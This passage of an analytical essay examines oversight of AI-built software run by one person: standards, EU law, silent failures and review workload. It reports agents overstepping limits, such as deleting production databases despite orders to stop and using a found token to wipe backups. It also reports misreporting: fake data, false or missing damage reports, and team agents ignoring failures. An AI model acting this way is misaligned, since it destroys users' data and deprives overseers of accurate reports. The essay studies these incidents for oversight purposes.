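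These replies show that oversight can work, but not that a particular overseer can do it. Green wants agencies to provide evidence that their proposed oversight works, then submit that evidence to democratic review before adopting an algorithm. A one-person business has nobody to submit the evidence to, but it can still collect it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes several measures for people who review AI-built software. One is the share of deliberately planted faults that a reviewer catches without help, measured at intervals. Another is how often the reviewer overrules the machine compared with how often it is known to be wrong, since someone who never overrules a machine that makes mistakes isn't reviewing it.

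### Knowing enough for the task

An overseer does not need perfect knowledge, according to Sterz and colleagues. She can be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. This allows a weaker standard than understanding the program, one that concerns what the system does to people. The billing operator might meet it if she can do five things:

1. Say what the system must never do. It must never charge a card twice for one invoice, take money after a cancellation, refund more than a customer paid, or show one gym's members to another gym. She can write this list from her knowledge of the trade, without reading any code.
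2. Say how a breach would show. For double charges, she might compare the payment processor's own list of charges with the invoices every morning. Total revenue won't do, for the reason given above.
3. Stop the harm. She needs to be able to halt charges without relying on the agent that may have caused the problem, and to have tried it.
4. Restore what was lost. Halting the charges doesn't return anyone's money or correct the records, so she needs a way to do both.
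5. Explain what happened to someone who was harmed, including what she has done about it.

In Ginac's invented example, the payment engineer's outdated theory misled her about the duplicate charges. An operator who met this standard but had no theory at all would have found the duplicates the next morning by comparing two lists. She would not have known why they happened, but she could have stopped the charges and refunded the customers while an agent looked for the cause.

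The standard has at least three weaknesses. The first is that the operator can only list harms she has thought of. Suppose an agent changes how the service rounds tax, and hundreds of customers each pay a cent too little for a year. If "never collect the wrong tax" isn't on her list, or if she has no independent figure to compare, the other four abilities won't help her. A person with a theory of the program might have seen the risk when the agent proposed the change.

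The fifth ability is also harder than it looks. The operator can show the gym owner which charges the service made and when, because the records are separate from the agent's account of the charges. She can also repeat the agent's explanation of why the service added $1.30 to one member's bill, but she may be unable to tell whether it is true. I would accept her explanation if she stated the rule, showed whether the charge followed it, and admitted what she did not know. Someone who had lost more money might reasonably want a fuller explanation.

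Finally, some harms can't be repaired. A refund mostly corrects a double charge, but no one can make leaked bank details secret again. Bainbridge faced the same problem with plants that fail too fast for a human to respond. She wrote that if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. Likewise, an operator who can't meet the standard for some function shouldn't offer it. She might, for instance, let her payment processor store card numbers.

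This standard is lower than requiring the operator to understand her program in Naur's sense, but that requirement is mostly unrealistic for a 300,000-line service with one owner. The standard is still demanding compared with what she does now, since her morning screen fails the second requirement and she has never practiced the third. She and others can also see when she fails it, which is an advantage over a general promise of human oversight. For example, someone could plant a double charge in a copy of the service and see whether she notices. I think the standard is a reasonable minimum where harms are visible and reversible, but too weak elsewhere.

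### What European law requires

EU law has the most explicit rules on these questions, and they can apply to a business outside the EU that sells there. None of them requires the billing operator to understand her code.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the theories above. Providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and must stay aware of the temptation to over-rely on it. Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in this list, though they consider it a loose collection. Article 14 requires knowledge of the system's limitations but not necessarily of every detail, so it is closer to the weaker standard than to Naur's.

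Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). These are certain regulated products and their safety components, and systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. In June 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

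Article 14 does not currently apply to the operator, because ordinary subscription billing is not on the Act's high-risk list. The service may not even be an AI system, which the Act defines as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs. Code that multiplies a price by a tax rate does not do this, even if an AI wrote it. Running a small operation would not exempt her, since the Act counts a natural person who uses an AI system under her own authority as a "deployer." Her position would change if she had an agent judge whether people were creditworthy, which is a listed use. If she used a general-purpose agent for a high-risk purpose, she could also become its legal "provider" and take on heavier duties.

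The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software that customers use online, and has no exemption for one-person manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, through national laws that each member state has to pass. An injured person must show that a defect caused damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless, so "An agent wrote it and I didn't know" is no defense. Manufacturers can sometimes escape liability for defects that arose after a sale, but not if their own software updates caused them, which matters to someone who releases 40 changes a day.

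However, individuals can claim compensation under the directive for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not for purely financial loss. A gym member whom the service charges twice would have to rely on contract, consumer or payment law. An operator whose agents built a heating controller or a medication calculator would be much more exposed to claims under the directive than the billing operator.

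The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning of it. From 11 December 2027, they must also assess security risks, design products to be secure and provide security updates. The law generally doesn't cover a service that customers use only through a website. If the billing operator also offers a phone app, the law covers the app and the remote services it needs to work. Very small firms must also report, but authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline.

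## Organizations also run systems that nobody fully understands. Is one person with agents different?

The billing operator could reply that this is an ordinary company whose staff happen to be software, and that nobody holds a bank or an airline to such a standard. No employee of either knows all of its software. The chief executive probably can't read code, but she is still responsible for what the software does, and she hires people because they can do work that she can't. Even the programmers rely on libraries, ready-made code written by other people, most of which they have never read.

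Storey argues that software development has never required anyone to understand a whole system, only enough understanding across the team to change it safely. She cites *A field study of the software design process for large systems* (Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe, 1988), which draws on interviews with people on 17 large projects. Passages quoted on the C2 wiki's page on the study describe a "thin spread of application knowledge", meaning that few of the staff knew much about the field the software was for. Many projects had one or two people who took prime responsibility for the design. On about a third of the projects, one such person had remarkable control over the direction, and colleagues sometimes said that person had saved the system.

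But Curtis and colleagues listed the thin spread of knowledge as a problem that hurt productivity and quality. The projects coped because a few people did have that knowledge.

In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) compares agents to the other teams he relied on when he managed engineers at larger organizations. If another team gave his team a service for resizing images, he would read the instructions and start using it, and would look at the code only if something went wrong. He now treats agents much the same way and no longer reviews every line, even for production systems. This makes him uneasy because agents, unlike human teams, can't be held accountable for their work and have no reputation to lose. He also worries that each time unchecked code turns out fine, he becomes more likely to trust the agent when he shouldn't.

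Haldar, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, is less worried. He points out that businesses deliberately borrow to do more than their own money would allow, though this leverage magnifies losses as well as gains. A start-up still looking for customers may sensibly take on cognitive debt in the same way, putting off understanding what it builds. He also calls abstraction "a license to forget". Someone writing an app can't also keep the operating system and the physics of the processor in mind, and trying to would leave her little attention for the app. The aim should be to understand the right layer for the decision at hand.

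This is a good argument for not reading everything, but it covers only part of the operator's code. She can forget how her database works because its makers maintain it and many other businesses would notice if it lost records. Only her business uses her refund code, and no human maintains it. The comparison with debt also understates her problem, because a borrower, unlike her, knows roughly how much she owes, and the gym members who would share the losses never agreed to the risk. Haldar himself concedes that for most software people can't yet confidently discard an agent's code and regenerate it, and that losing the theory of a system is dangerous.

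### When a large organization didn't know

An air traffic failure shows scattered knowledge in practice. On 28 August 2023, the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the plan contained the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software confused the two and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It then shut itself down, as its designers intended, to keep bad data from the controllers. The backup ran the same software and did the same, so both were down within about 20 seconds. The failure affected more than 700,000 people.

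Nobody at NATS could explain the repeated failures. The engineers on site each covered 50 to 60 systems and could do little beyond a first diagnosis and a restart. A specialist who specialized in about five systems was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. More than three hours passed before the team asked a design expert for help, and more than four before it asked the manufacturer. NATS's experts knew each of the two connected systems well, but the failures came from the interaction between the systems, which the manufacturer understood better. The manufacturer estimated that it found the solution within 30 minutes of the call.

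So the organization was slow and disorganized about finding the right person, but there was a right person to find.

### What a company supplies besides extra hands

The billing operator has no equivalent of the manufacturer for most of her 300,000 lines of code. But an agent can read any part of the code on request, which is a real advantage over a chain of phone calls, and it might well have traced the stuck flight plan in less than four hours. At NATS, everyone knew that the engineer on site had general knowledge and the manufacturer had deep knowledge. The billing operator can't easily tell how well an agent understands her code, because it may explain code it has misread as fluently as code it has understood.

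Companies also separate duties, so that no one can complete a risky task alone. The clerk who enters a supplier's bank details can't also approve the payment. At NATS, the design experts know the systems best but may not change live ones. One person can reproduce much of this with agents. The operator can let one agent write refund code but not release it, and let another release code but not edit it. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even if an agent's judgment is poor. But two agents may make the same errors. And while separation in a company also restrains the boss, the operator holds every password and can lift any limit when she is in a hurry.

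People disagree more about whether agents can supply a reason to object. The software consultant Stephan Schwab argues in Caimito Agile Life's *The One-Person AI Company Is a Greed Fantasy* (2026) that a swarm of agents multiplies one person's output without adding a second independent mind. The operator chose the goal, the documents and the measure of success, so her agents may debate three solutions to the wrong problem. Even the agent she appoints as critic plays a role she wrote. A colleague brings experience she didn't select, and has a motive to challenge a bad decision because he will be on call when it fails.

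Schwab offers no data, and his firm sells training and senior staff to software teams, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He accepts that agents can catch one another's inconsistencies. His point about shared framing seems right, but he goes too far when he writes that the agent never complains. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave teams of agents consulting jobs that raised an ethical problem, and some agents did object by email. Agents with narrow tasks ignored those emails, then dropped the objectors from later ones. The objectors had no power to stop the work. A human colleague can refuse to sign, resign or tell a regulator (though many keep quiet to protect their salaries). The operator could let any agent's objection halt a change until she has read it, but she alone would still decide whether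 the objection had merit.

Colleagues also bring long memory. In Schwab's examples, one remembers the customer who nearly left when the company tried the same thing three years ago, and another knows why an apparently redundant check exists. An agent has only the notes and code from earlier sessions. Notes can remain after employees leave, so an operator who keeps good ones might do better than a company with high turnover. However, someone must first realize that something is worth recording. According to a passage on Willison's weblog, friction used to maintain some of this knowledge, because a programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage code had to read it and ask questions. An agent can make the change without anyone having that conversation.

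Agents compare most favorably with an organization's staff when the job is being on call. NATS calculated that keeping a specialist on site at all times would take 102 more people and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. An operator can have an agent start work whenever an alarm goes off. The review also found that no single person at NATS was accountable for managing the whole incident, which can't happen in a one-person firm. But if the operator is ill or on a plane, nobody else can decide to halt every payment or take calls from angry gym owners, unless she has already authorized an agent to do so.

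### Appointing agents to the jobs of a company

Some businesses already give agents job titles. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let an agent run a small shop and later gave it a manager, an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but that the chief executive struggled with authority. Fortune (2026) describes shops set up by Andon Labs in which a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, customers and logistics. One lead agent hired two full-time workers, whose legal employer is Andon Labs.

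In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a team behaves as well as one agent working alone. In their software tasks, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000, but it could not do both. The test set had 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, so a program had to catch 27, and the average would be $1,445 even if it treated nobody else. Each program therefore showed which goal the agents had favored.

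Teams favored cost, and with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, they caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 and 1 with the other two. The order changed in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. In ten consulting tasks, the gap was clear with one older model and smaller with most of the rest. An operator therefore can't predict a team's behavior from its model's capability or from how the same model behaves alone.

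To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished sepsis program on real data, so they saw its failures less often. When they did see a failure, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to ignore it, explain it away or call it another agent's job. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility, after the psychological finding that bystanders are slower to help when others are present. After they adjusted for whether agents tested the program, found failures and tried to fix them, the single agent's average advantage on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. These behaviors explained much less of the gap in the news task. The researchers also did not assign the behaviors at random, so the sepsis result doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

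They also tried ways to make the teams' work safer. In one, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the whole system's safety and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification for all the coders before dividing up the work. The table shows the estimated gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models.

| | Sepsis | News |
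|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The lead and the specification worked reliably mainly when used together. Group chat helped somewhat with the stronger models on the sepsis task, but not reliably. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system did not reliably close it either. Shen and colleagues had found that reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work, which may explain why review was unreliable. In one case, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximized misinformation, although the reviewer had written a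 more balanced method itself.

Both studies compared teams of agents with a single agent, so neither shows that human teams do better. The tasks also forced a choice between safety and money, but most of the billing service's forty daily changes don't. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Shen and colleagues found no general gap between teams and single agents for two OpenAI models, although one model scored poorly on ethics even when working alone and the other struggled to follow the instructions for working in a team.

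An operator who appoints one agent as tester, another as compliance officer and a third as finance chief may not get what those jobs provide in a company. Storey (2026) warns that extra agents may also add decisions that nobody sees. A single agent may be safer for a change it can handle from start to finish. If the operator needs a team, she could make one agent responsible for what customers are finally charged, have it run whole billing cycles on copied records, and give every agent her list of things the service must never do. Giving a safety lead permission to change any file conflicts with the separation of duties, but the operator could reduce the conflict by not letting the lead release code or move money.

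### A part that no person knows

The objection is right that one person's knowledge of a system is normally incomplete. No engineer at NATS knew their whole system, so it would be unfair to fault the billing operator for not knowing all of hers. But in a working organization, most parts have somebody who knows them, either on staff or at a supplier, and managers rely on those people. The billing service is different because most of its own code has never had anyone who knew it.

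Companies also end up with parts that nobody there understands, because staff leave and suppliers close. But somebody usually understood those parts once, and former employees may still be reachable.

At a large billing company, staff could pass along the gym owner's question about the $1.30 until it reached whoever made the rule, or until everyone admitted that they didn't know, but the operator can only ask an agent.

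## Which failures go unnoticed?

The billing operator learned about the extra $1.30 only because a gym owner wrote to ask about it. She would soon hear about a loud failure, such as a crash or a deleted database, because customers complain within minutes and her morning screen shows that the site is down. A silent failure does harm while every signal the operator watches looks normal. The site is up, the tests pass and money comes in, so the harm continues until someone happens to look in the right place.

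### Two loud failures

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people make software by describing it. According to SaaStr, he told the agent eleven times in capital letters to stop making changes, but it still deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies. Lemkin had not realized that the live app and the version under development shared one database, which made the deletion possible. He later recovered the data. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that the company would automatically give the two versions separate databases.

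*How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in Alexey Grigorev's newsletter alexeyondata, gives a fuller account of a 2026 case. On 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent worked through Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a file listing everything it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud as empty and started building duplicates of what already existed. He stopped it, asked the agent to delete the duplicates, and fetched the old file so that the agent could compare it with the current one. The agent replaced the current file with the old one, then ran a command that destroys everything listed in the file, including the live platform for his DataTalks.Club courses, which held two and a half years of students' homework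 and projects.

Grigorev found the platform down and, about an hour after the deletion, asked Amazon for help. Its staff restored the database 24 hours later. He blames himself more than the agent, which had advised him to keep the two projects separate. He had refused to do so to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Nobody could have overlooked either loss for long, but each incident also involved a failure that was harder to notice. TechTarget quotes a post in which Lemkin complained that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports". Grigorev believed he had daily backups, but the automatic ones disappeared along with the database. That weakness existed before the agent made any changes, and he had never fully tested whether he could restore the data.

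### What keeps a failure silent

Failures often harm someone other than the person watching the system. If a stranger copies members' addresses from a gym's system, the members may suffer for it, while the operator's revenue and error counts stay the same. The harm in each case may also be too small for anyone to complain about, even if the total is large.

Sometimes a failure is recorded but nobody looks at the record. A database log may show that a stranger downloaded the whole member list, but an operator who never opens the log won't find out. The hardest failures to notice come from a misunderstanding that is in both the code and its test. For example, an agent that mistakes a paused subscription for a canceled one may write code that deletes the member's saved card, then a test that confirms the card is gone, so the test keeps passing even though the card should have been kept.

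### A refund prorated twice

Suppose a gym member pays $30 for a 30-day month and cancels after 20 days. A third of the month remains, so the refund should be $10. One piece of the billing code calculates the $10 and passes it to a second piece, which was written to receive the full price. The second piece takes a third of the $10, and the member gets $3.33. Each piece does what its description says, and an agent reading either one alone would find nothing wrong.

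If *P* is the price and *u* is the unused share of the month, the refund should be *P* × *u*, but the service pays *P* × *u*². The error depends on the day of cancellation.

| Days used | Right refund | Refund paid | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30.00 | $30.00 | $0.00 |
| 5 | $25.00 | $20.83 | $4.17 |
| 15 | $15.00 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 20 | $10.00 | $3.33 | $6.67 |
| 29 | $1.00 | $0.03 | $0.97 |

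A member who cancels immediately gets the right amount, so a test that uses only that case would pass.

Suppose also that the fault affects 5% of refunds, perhaps because an older part of the code handles refunds for members who once paused their subscriptions. If the service pays 2,000 refunds a month and each should be $10, those 100 members lose a total of $667 a month, or about $8,000 a year. Total refunds fall from $20,000 to $19,333. The operator could easily mistake this 3.3% drop for an ordinary slow month, especially since it makes the service's figures look slightly better.

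The morning comparison that would catch double charges doesn't help here, because the service's records and the payment processor's both show a refund of $3.33. The refund also doesn't break the operator's rule against paying back more than a customer paid.

Few members will work out what the gym owes them. If two of the hundred write in, the operator will probably ask an agent, which may read the code and explain that the service refunds only the unused part of the month. That is the correct policy, and she may pass the explanation on without checking the amounts refunded.

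### Data open to strangers

Exposed data is the best-measured kind of silent failure, because outsiders can test for it. In many AI-built apps, the web page connects directly to a database at a hosting company such as Supabase, using a key that anyone can read in the page. This is safe if the database has row-level security, which is a set of rules that limit which records each visitor can see or change. Without those rules, anyone can use the key to see or change any record, yet the app looks and works the same for honest users.

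Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had this fault when it became famous in January 2026. Its founder said publicly that he had written none of the code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, describes how the company's researchers found the key within minutes while browsing the site like ordinary users. The key let them read and change the whole database, including 1.5 million access tokens (which work like passwords for the agents), 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of those conversations contained keys to users' OpenAI accounts.

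Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 on 31 January, and the first repair came 83 minutes later. After a second repair, the researchers could still rewrite anyone's posts. They reported that too, then found more open tables, one with another 29,000 email addresses. The last repair came at 01:00, about three hours after the first report. It would have been easy to stop after the first repair, which secured the tables in the original report. Another researcher had found the exposure independently, so others may have found it and not reported it. One of Wiz's researchers told Fortune (2026) that the company had seen the same exposure in many other AI-built apps.

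Several groups have tried to measure how common such faults are. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes a script that visited the homepages of apps in a showcase for Lovable, a popular AI app builder. The script changed each page's database request to cover everything instead of the few records the page needed. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, 2026) reports a search by the security firm RedAccess for public apps and files made with four such platforms. In the most thorough study, *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), Deng, Fan and Meng collected 9,041 open-source apps that Claude Code or Lovable had written almost entirely, and drew 200 at random from the 984 that were live web apps. AI auditors examined each of the 200 four times, and a flaw counted only if two people then agreed it was exploitable. *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded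 Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026), by the security vendor Symbiotic Security, reports a scan of live apps that use Supabase.

| Scan | Sample | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 Lovable apps, homepages only | Database open to strangers | 10.3% |
| RedAccess in Axios, May 2026 | 380,000 public apps and files | Sensitive company data | About 1.3% |
| Deng and colleagues, June 2026 | 200 live apps with public code | Any exploitable flaw | 91% |
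| | | Broken access control | 64% |
| Symbiotic Security, June 2026 | 1,072 live apps using Supabase | Any flaw | 98% |
| | | A critical flaw | 16% |

The shares range from about 1% to 98% mainly because the scans counted different things. Palmer looked for one fault, from the outside, on one page of each app, so 10.3% is probably too low for those apps as a whole. About half of Symbiotic Security's findings were low-severity or informational, so the 16% figure is more informative than the 98%. Some sources also have an interest in the result. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, and the security firms sell protection. Two platforms told Axios that RedAccess had not given them the addresses they needed to check its findings, and several pointed out that some owners want their apps to be public. Axios did confirm several serious leaks itself, including internal financial information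 from a Brazilian bank.

Deng's figure for broken access control is the most useful one here. In about two thirds of the apps, someone could see or do something they should not have been able to. But the typical app in the study had about 8,000 lines of code and took eight days to build, so the figure may not hold for a 300,000-line service whose owner has worked on it for months. Larger apps in the study had more flaws in total but fewer per thousand lines.

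Two of the examples would especially worry a billing operator. Palmer describes adding a record with the payment status "paid" to a paid Lovable-built site without paying. Deng and colleagues found an app whose login code looked up the email address and let the person in without checking the password, next to a note to add the check later. Real customers who type their correct passwords get in, so they have no reason to suspect anything.

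Automatic checks can give false confidence. Lovable introduced a security scanner in April 2025, but Palmer found that it only checked whether a row-level security rule existed, not whether the rule was correct. An operator could therefore see a clean result while the database was still exposed.

### Wrong calculations

Programmers call faults like the double proration logical bugs, meaning that the code runs but produces the wrong result. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that researchers most often reported functional bugs, where code does not do what it should, and stability bugs, which tend to be easier to notice.

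A wrong result can go unnoticed when the query behind it runs without an error. *GROUND* (2026) tested an AI model on 100 business questions from a synthetic benchmark, 82 of which called for a database query. Without the company's definitions of its measures, 95% of the model's queries ran without an error, but none returned the right result. With the definitions, half of the results were right. With the paper's own system, which also enforced rules about who may see which data, 95% were right.

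The score of zero is presumably due largely to the benchmark, which tested knowledge that a model could not have guessed, so it doesn't mean that agents get every calculation wrong. But running a small business also involves a lot of this kind of knowledge. If the operator asks how many members left in March, the agent has to decide whether paused members count as having left, and either choice produces a believable number.

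### Lost records and missing backups

A missing record goes unnoticed until someone or something needs it. An app fails at once if its table of current subscriptions disappears, but if invoices from two years ago disappear, nobody may notice until a tax inspector asks for them.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran 9,468 trials in which agents worked on an invented shop's data in nine kinds of database. Many of the tasks contained a trap. In one, agents had to tidy up by removing everything except five named tables, and the list left out a backup copy of the orders. With default settings, agents permanently destroyed protected records in 15% of trials on two popular databases, MySQL and SQLite, and in none on Cassandra, which automatically keeps a copy of a table before deleting it.

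In more than half of the trials with losses, only the backup copy of the orders was lost. A real shop would have kept taking orders, and its owner would have noticed the loss only when she needed the copy. The rates themselves don't transfer to the billing service, because Kaya and colleagues used small models, far weaker than those an operator would choose in late 2026, and tasks that made mistakes likely.

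Backups fail silently because nobody uses them on a normal day. Grigorev's disappeared with the database they were supposed to protect. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which supplies software that car rental businesses depend on, found a powerful access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage that held both the production database and its backups. The hosting company, Railway, had its own disaster backups. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), it restored the data within 30 minutes of speaking to the founder. Kaya and colleagues point out that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the data was recovered from a copy the agent could not reach. Neither Grigorev nor the founder of PocketOS had himself arranged for the copy that saved his data.

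### Missing duties and growing costs

A missing feature doesn't produce an error message. If the law entitles gym members to have their data deleted but no one asked an agent to build a deletion feature, every test of the existing features will still pass. Some of the apps that RedAccess found contained a hospital's summaries of doctor-patient conversations, and conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. On some of the platforms, an app was public unless its maker changed a setting, and the makers may never have known about the setting.

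The operator is usually responsible for noticing failures. According to the official vulnerability record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Lovable disputes the flaw Palmer reported because it says each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in its own app. An unnoticed leak also delays the legal response, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organization 72 hours to report a serious breach of personal data, counted from when it becomes aware of the breach.

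Growing cost is different because the operator pays for it herself, but she can still miss it if the bill rises a little each month and she attributes the increase to new customers. Grigorev might have gone on paying for a second copy of infrastructure he already had if he hadn't noticed the long list of new resources. Palmer's scan found apps that exposed their developers' keys for Google's map and AI services, which would let strangers run up charges in the developers' names. Both cases show how a cost could grow unseen, but neither account includes an actual bill.

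### An agent's false report

Most of what the operator knows about her system comes from what agents tell her, so a false report can hide any of the failures above. Lemkin's agent told him that he could not restore the deleted database, and he nearly believed it. SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation about backups, so it may have been mistaken rather than lying, but the effect on Lemkin would have been the same. He told Fortune that with hindsight he would have challenged the agent's statements and found out for himself.

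Kaya and colleagues compared agents' reports with the damage they had measured. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of it, mostly because it reached its step limit before it could report. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. Both figures are lower bounds because the automatic scoring accepted some misleading reports. Stronger models might do better. An operator is more likely to overlook damage when a fluent report denies it than when the report is missing, since a missing report should at least make her suspicious.

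### Ordinary bugs

People wrote software with faults that went unnoticed long before coding agents existed, and two human programmers could easily have prorated the same refund twice. Gao and colleagues describe a survey in which 34 practitioners and researchers said the hardest faults to diagnose in AI-written code were misunderstandings, unconfirmed assumptions and overlooked special cases. These faults are also the most like human mistakes. A mistaken command deletes the same records whoever types it, and Kaya and colleagues ran part of their study without AI, using a script to make 22 typical mistakes.

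The available figures don't establish that AI-built apps are worse than human-written ones. Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64% of their apps, compared with 3.74% in statistics from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks security flaws in web applications. But they warn against a direct comparison, and OWASP's data come from different kinds of software and different methods of detection. Four AI audits and two human experts would find more flaws in almost any app than a routine scan does. A fair test would put human-written apps of the same size, age and purpose through the same audit, which Deng and colleagues did not do.

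There is some evidence about what caused the flaws. For 110 of the 1,186, an agent had applied a protection in one part of the code but not in the others that needed it. In one app, an agent added a check to the new functions but left 11 older ones unprotected. Another 50 flaws came from temporary code that nobody finished, such as the login without a password check. Human programmers forget things too, but a person who wrote the older functions might remember that they exist. Explicitly asking agents for production-quality security reduced the number of flaws but did not eliminate them.

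### Counting what nobody has found

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often silent failures happen. People can report only the failures they notice, such as a deleted database. Undiscovered refund errors go unreported, so published incidents would look much the same whether such errors were rare or present in every billing system.

Scans avoid part of this problem because the researchers choose which apps to examine instead of waiting for a complaint. But they produce many false alarms. Deng's AI auditors raised 2,125 separate suspicions, and only 1,186 remained after the later checks. More importantly, a scan works best on things that are wrong in any business, such as a stranger being able to download a member list. It is less suited to catching a wrong refund, because $3.33 is the right amount for some customers and a general security scanner cannot determine which ones.

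An audit of results can find that kind of fault. The operator could pick refunds at random and work out each one by hand from the terms the member agreed to. If 5% of refunds are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 refunds, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. If she finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n* (the rule of three). Sixty correct refunds would therefore suggest a rate below 5%, and she would need 3,000 to get below one in a thousand.

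Deng and colleagues used the same rule on their own work. Two security researchers who had not seen the results examined 20 of the apps and found nothing the audit had missed, which suggests a miss rate below 3/20, or 15%. The rule applies only when the checker knows the right answer. The operator has to do the sums without relying on the code or on an agent's reading of it, and she has to know the policy, which she didn't in the case of the $1.30.

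Planted faults can show what share of faults the checks catch. Deng and colleagues also ran their audit on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure practice app, and it found 95.7% of the known flaws. The operator could do something similar by planting 20 wrong amounts in a copy of her service and running her usual checks. Suppose they catch 12 of the planted errors and 6 real ones. If real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones, the checks have found 60% of the real errors too, so there are about 10 in total and about 4 remain undetected.

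Real errors may well be harder to catch than planted ones, since people plant the errors they can imagine. An operator who has never thought of double proration won't plant it, and her checks could catch all 20 planted errors while the service keeps paying $3.33.

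## Can the operator, or a second AI, review every change?

Checking a sample of refunds can reveal a fault, but only after customers have lost money. Reviewing each change before it merges could catch the fault sooner. The billing service merges 40 changes a day, and if each has 150 lines, the reviewer would have to read 6,000 lines a day.

### The arithmetic of reading

People find fewer errors when they read code quickly. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analyzed reviews of several hundred programs and found 200 lines an hour or less to be an effective rate. Even at that rate, reviewers caught only somewhat more than half of the defects. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which covers 2,500 reviews at Cisco, concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code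 at all. It recommends staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

The Cisco figures come from a company that sells review software, but other data show the same pattern. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes an organization where programmers checked their own code at over 700 lines an hour and found 14% of the defects. Their colleagues, reading at a little over 200 lines an hour, found 68%. Some of that difference may be because the colleagues hadn't written the code.

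| Lines read per hour | Hours to read one day's changes | Hours to read the whole system once |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 300 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 12 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 300 |

At 300 lines an hour, the operator would need 20 hours a day to keep up. If she managed four careful hours, she would cover eight of each day's 40 changes. Reading the whole system once at that pace would take her 250 days, during which her agents would merge another 10,000 changes. These speeds are also for programmers, and she can follow only short stretches of code.

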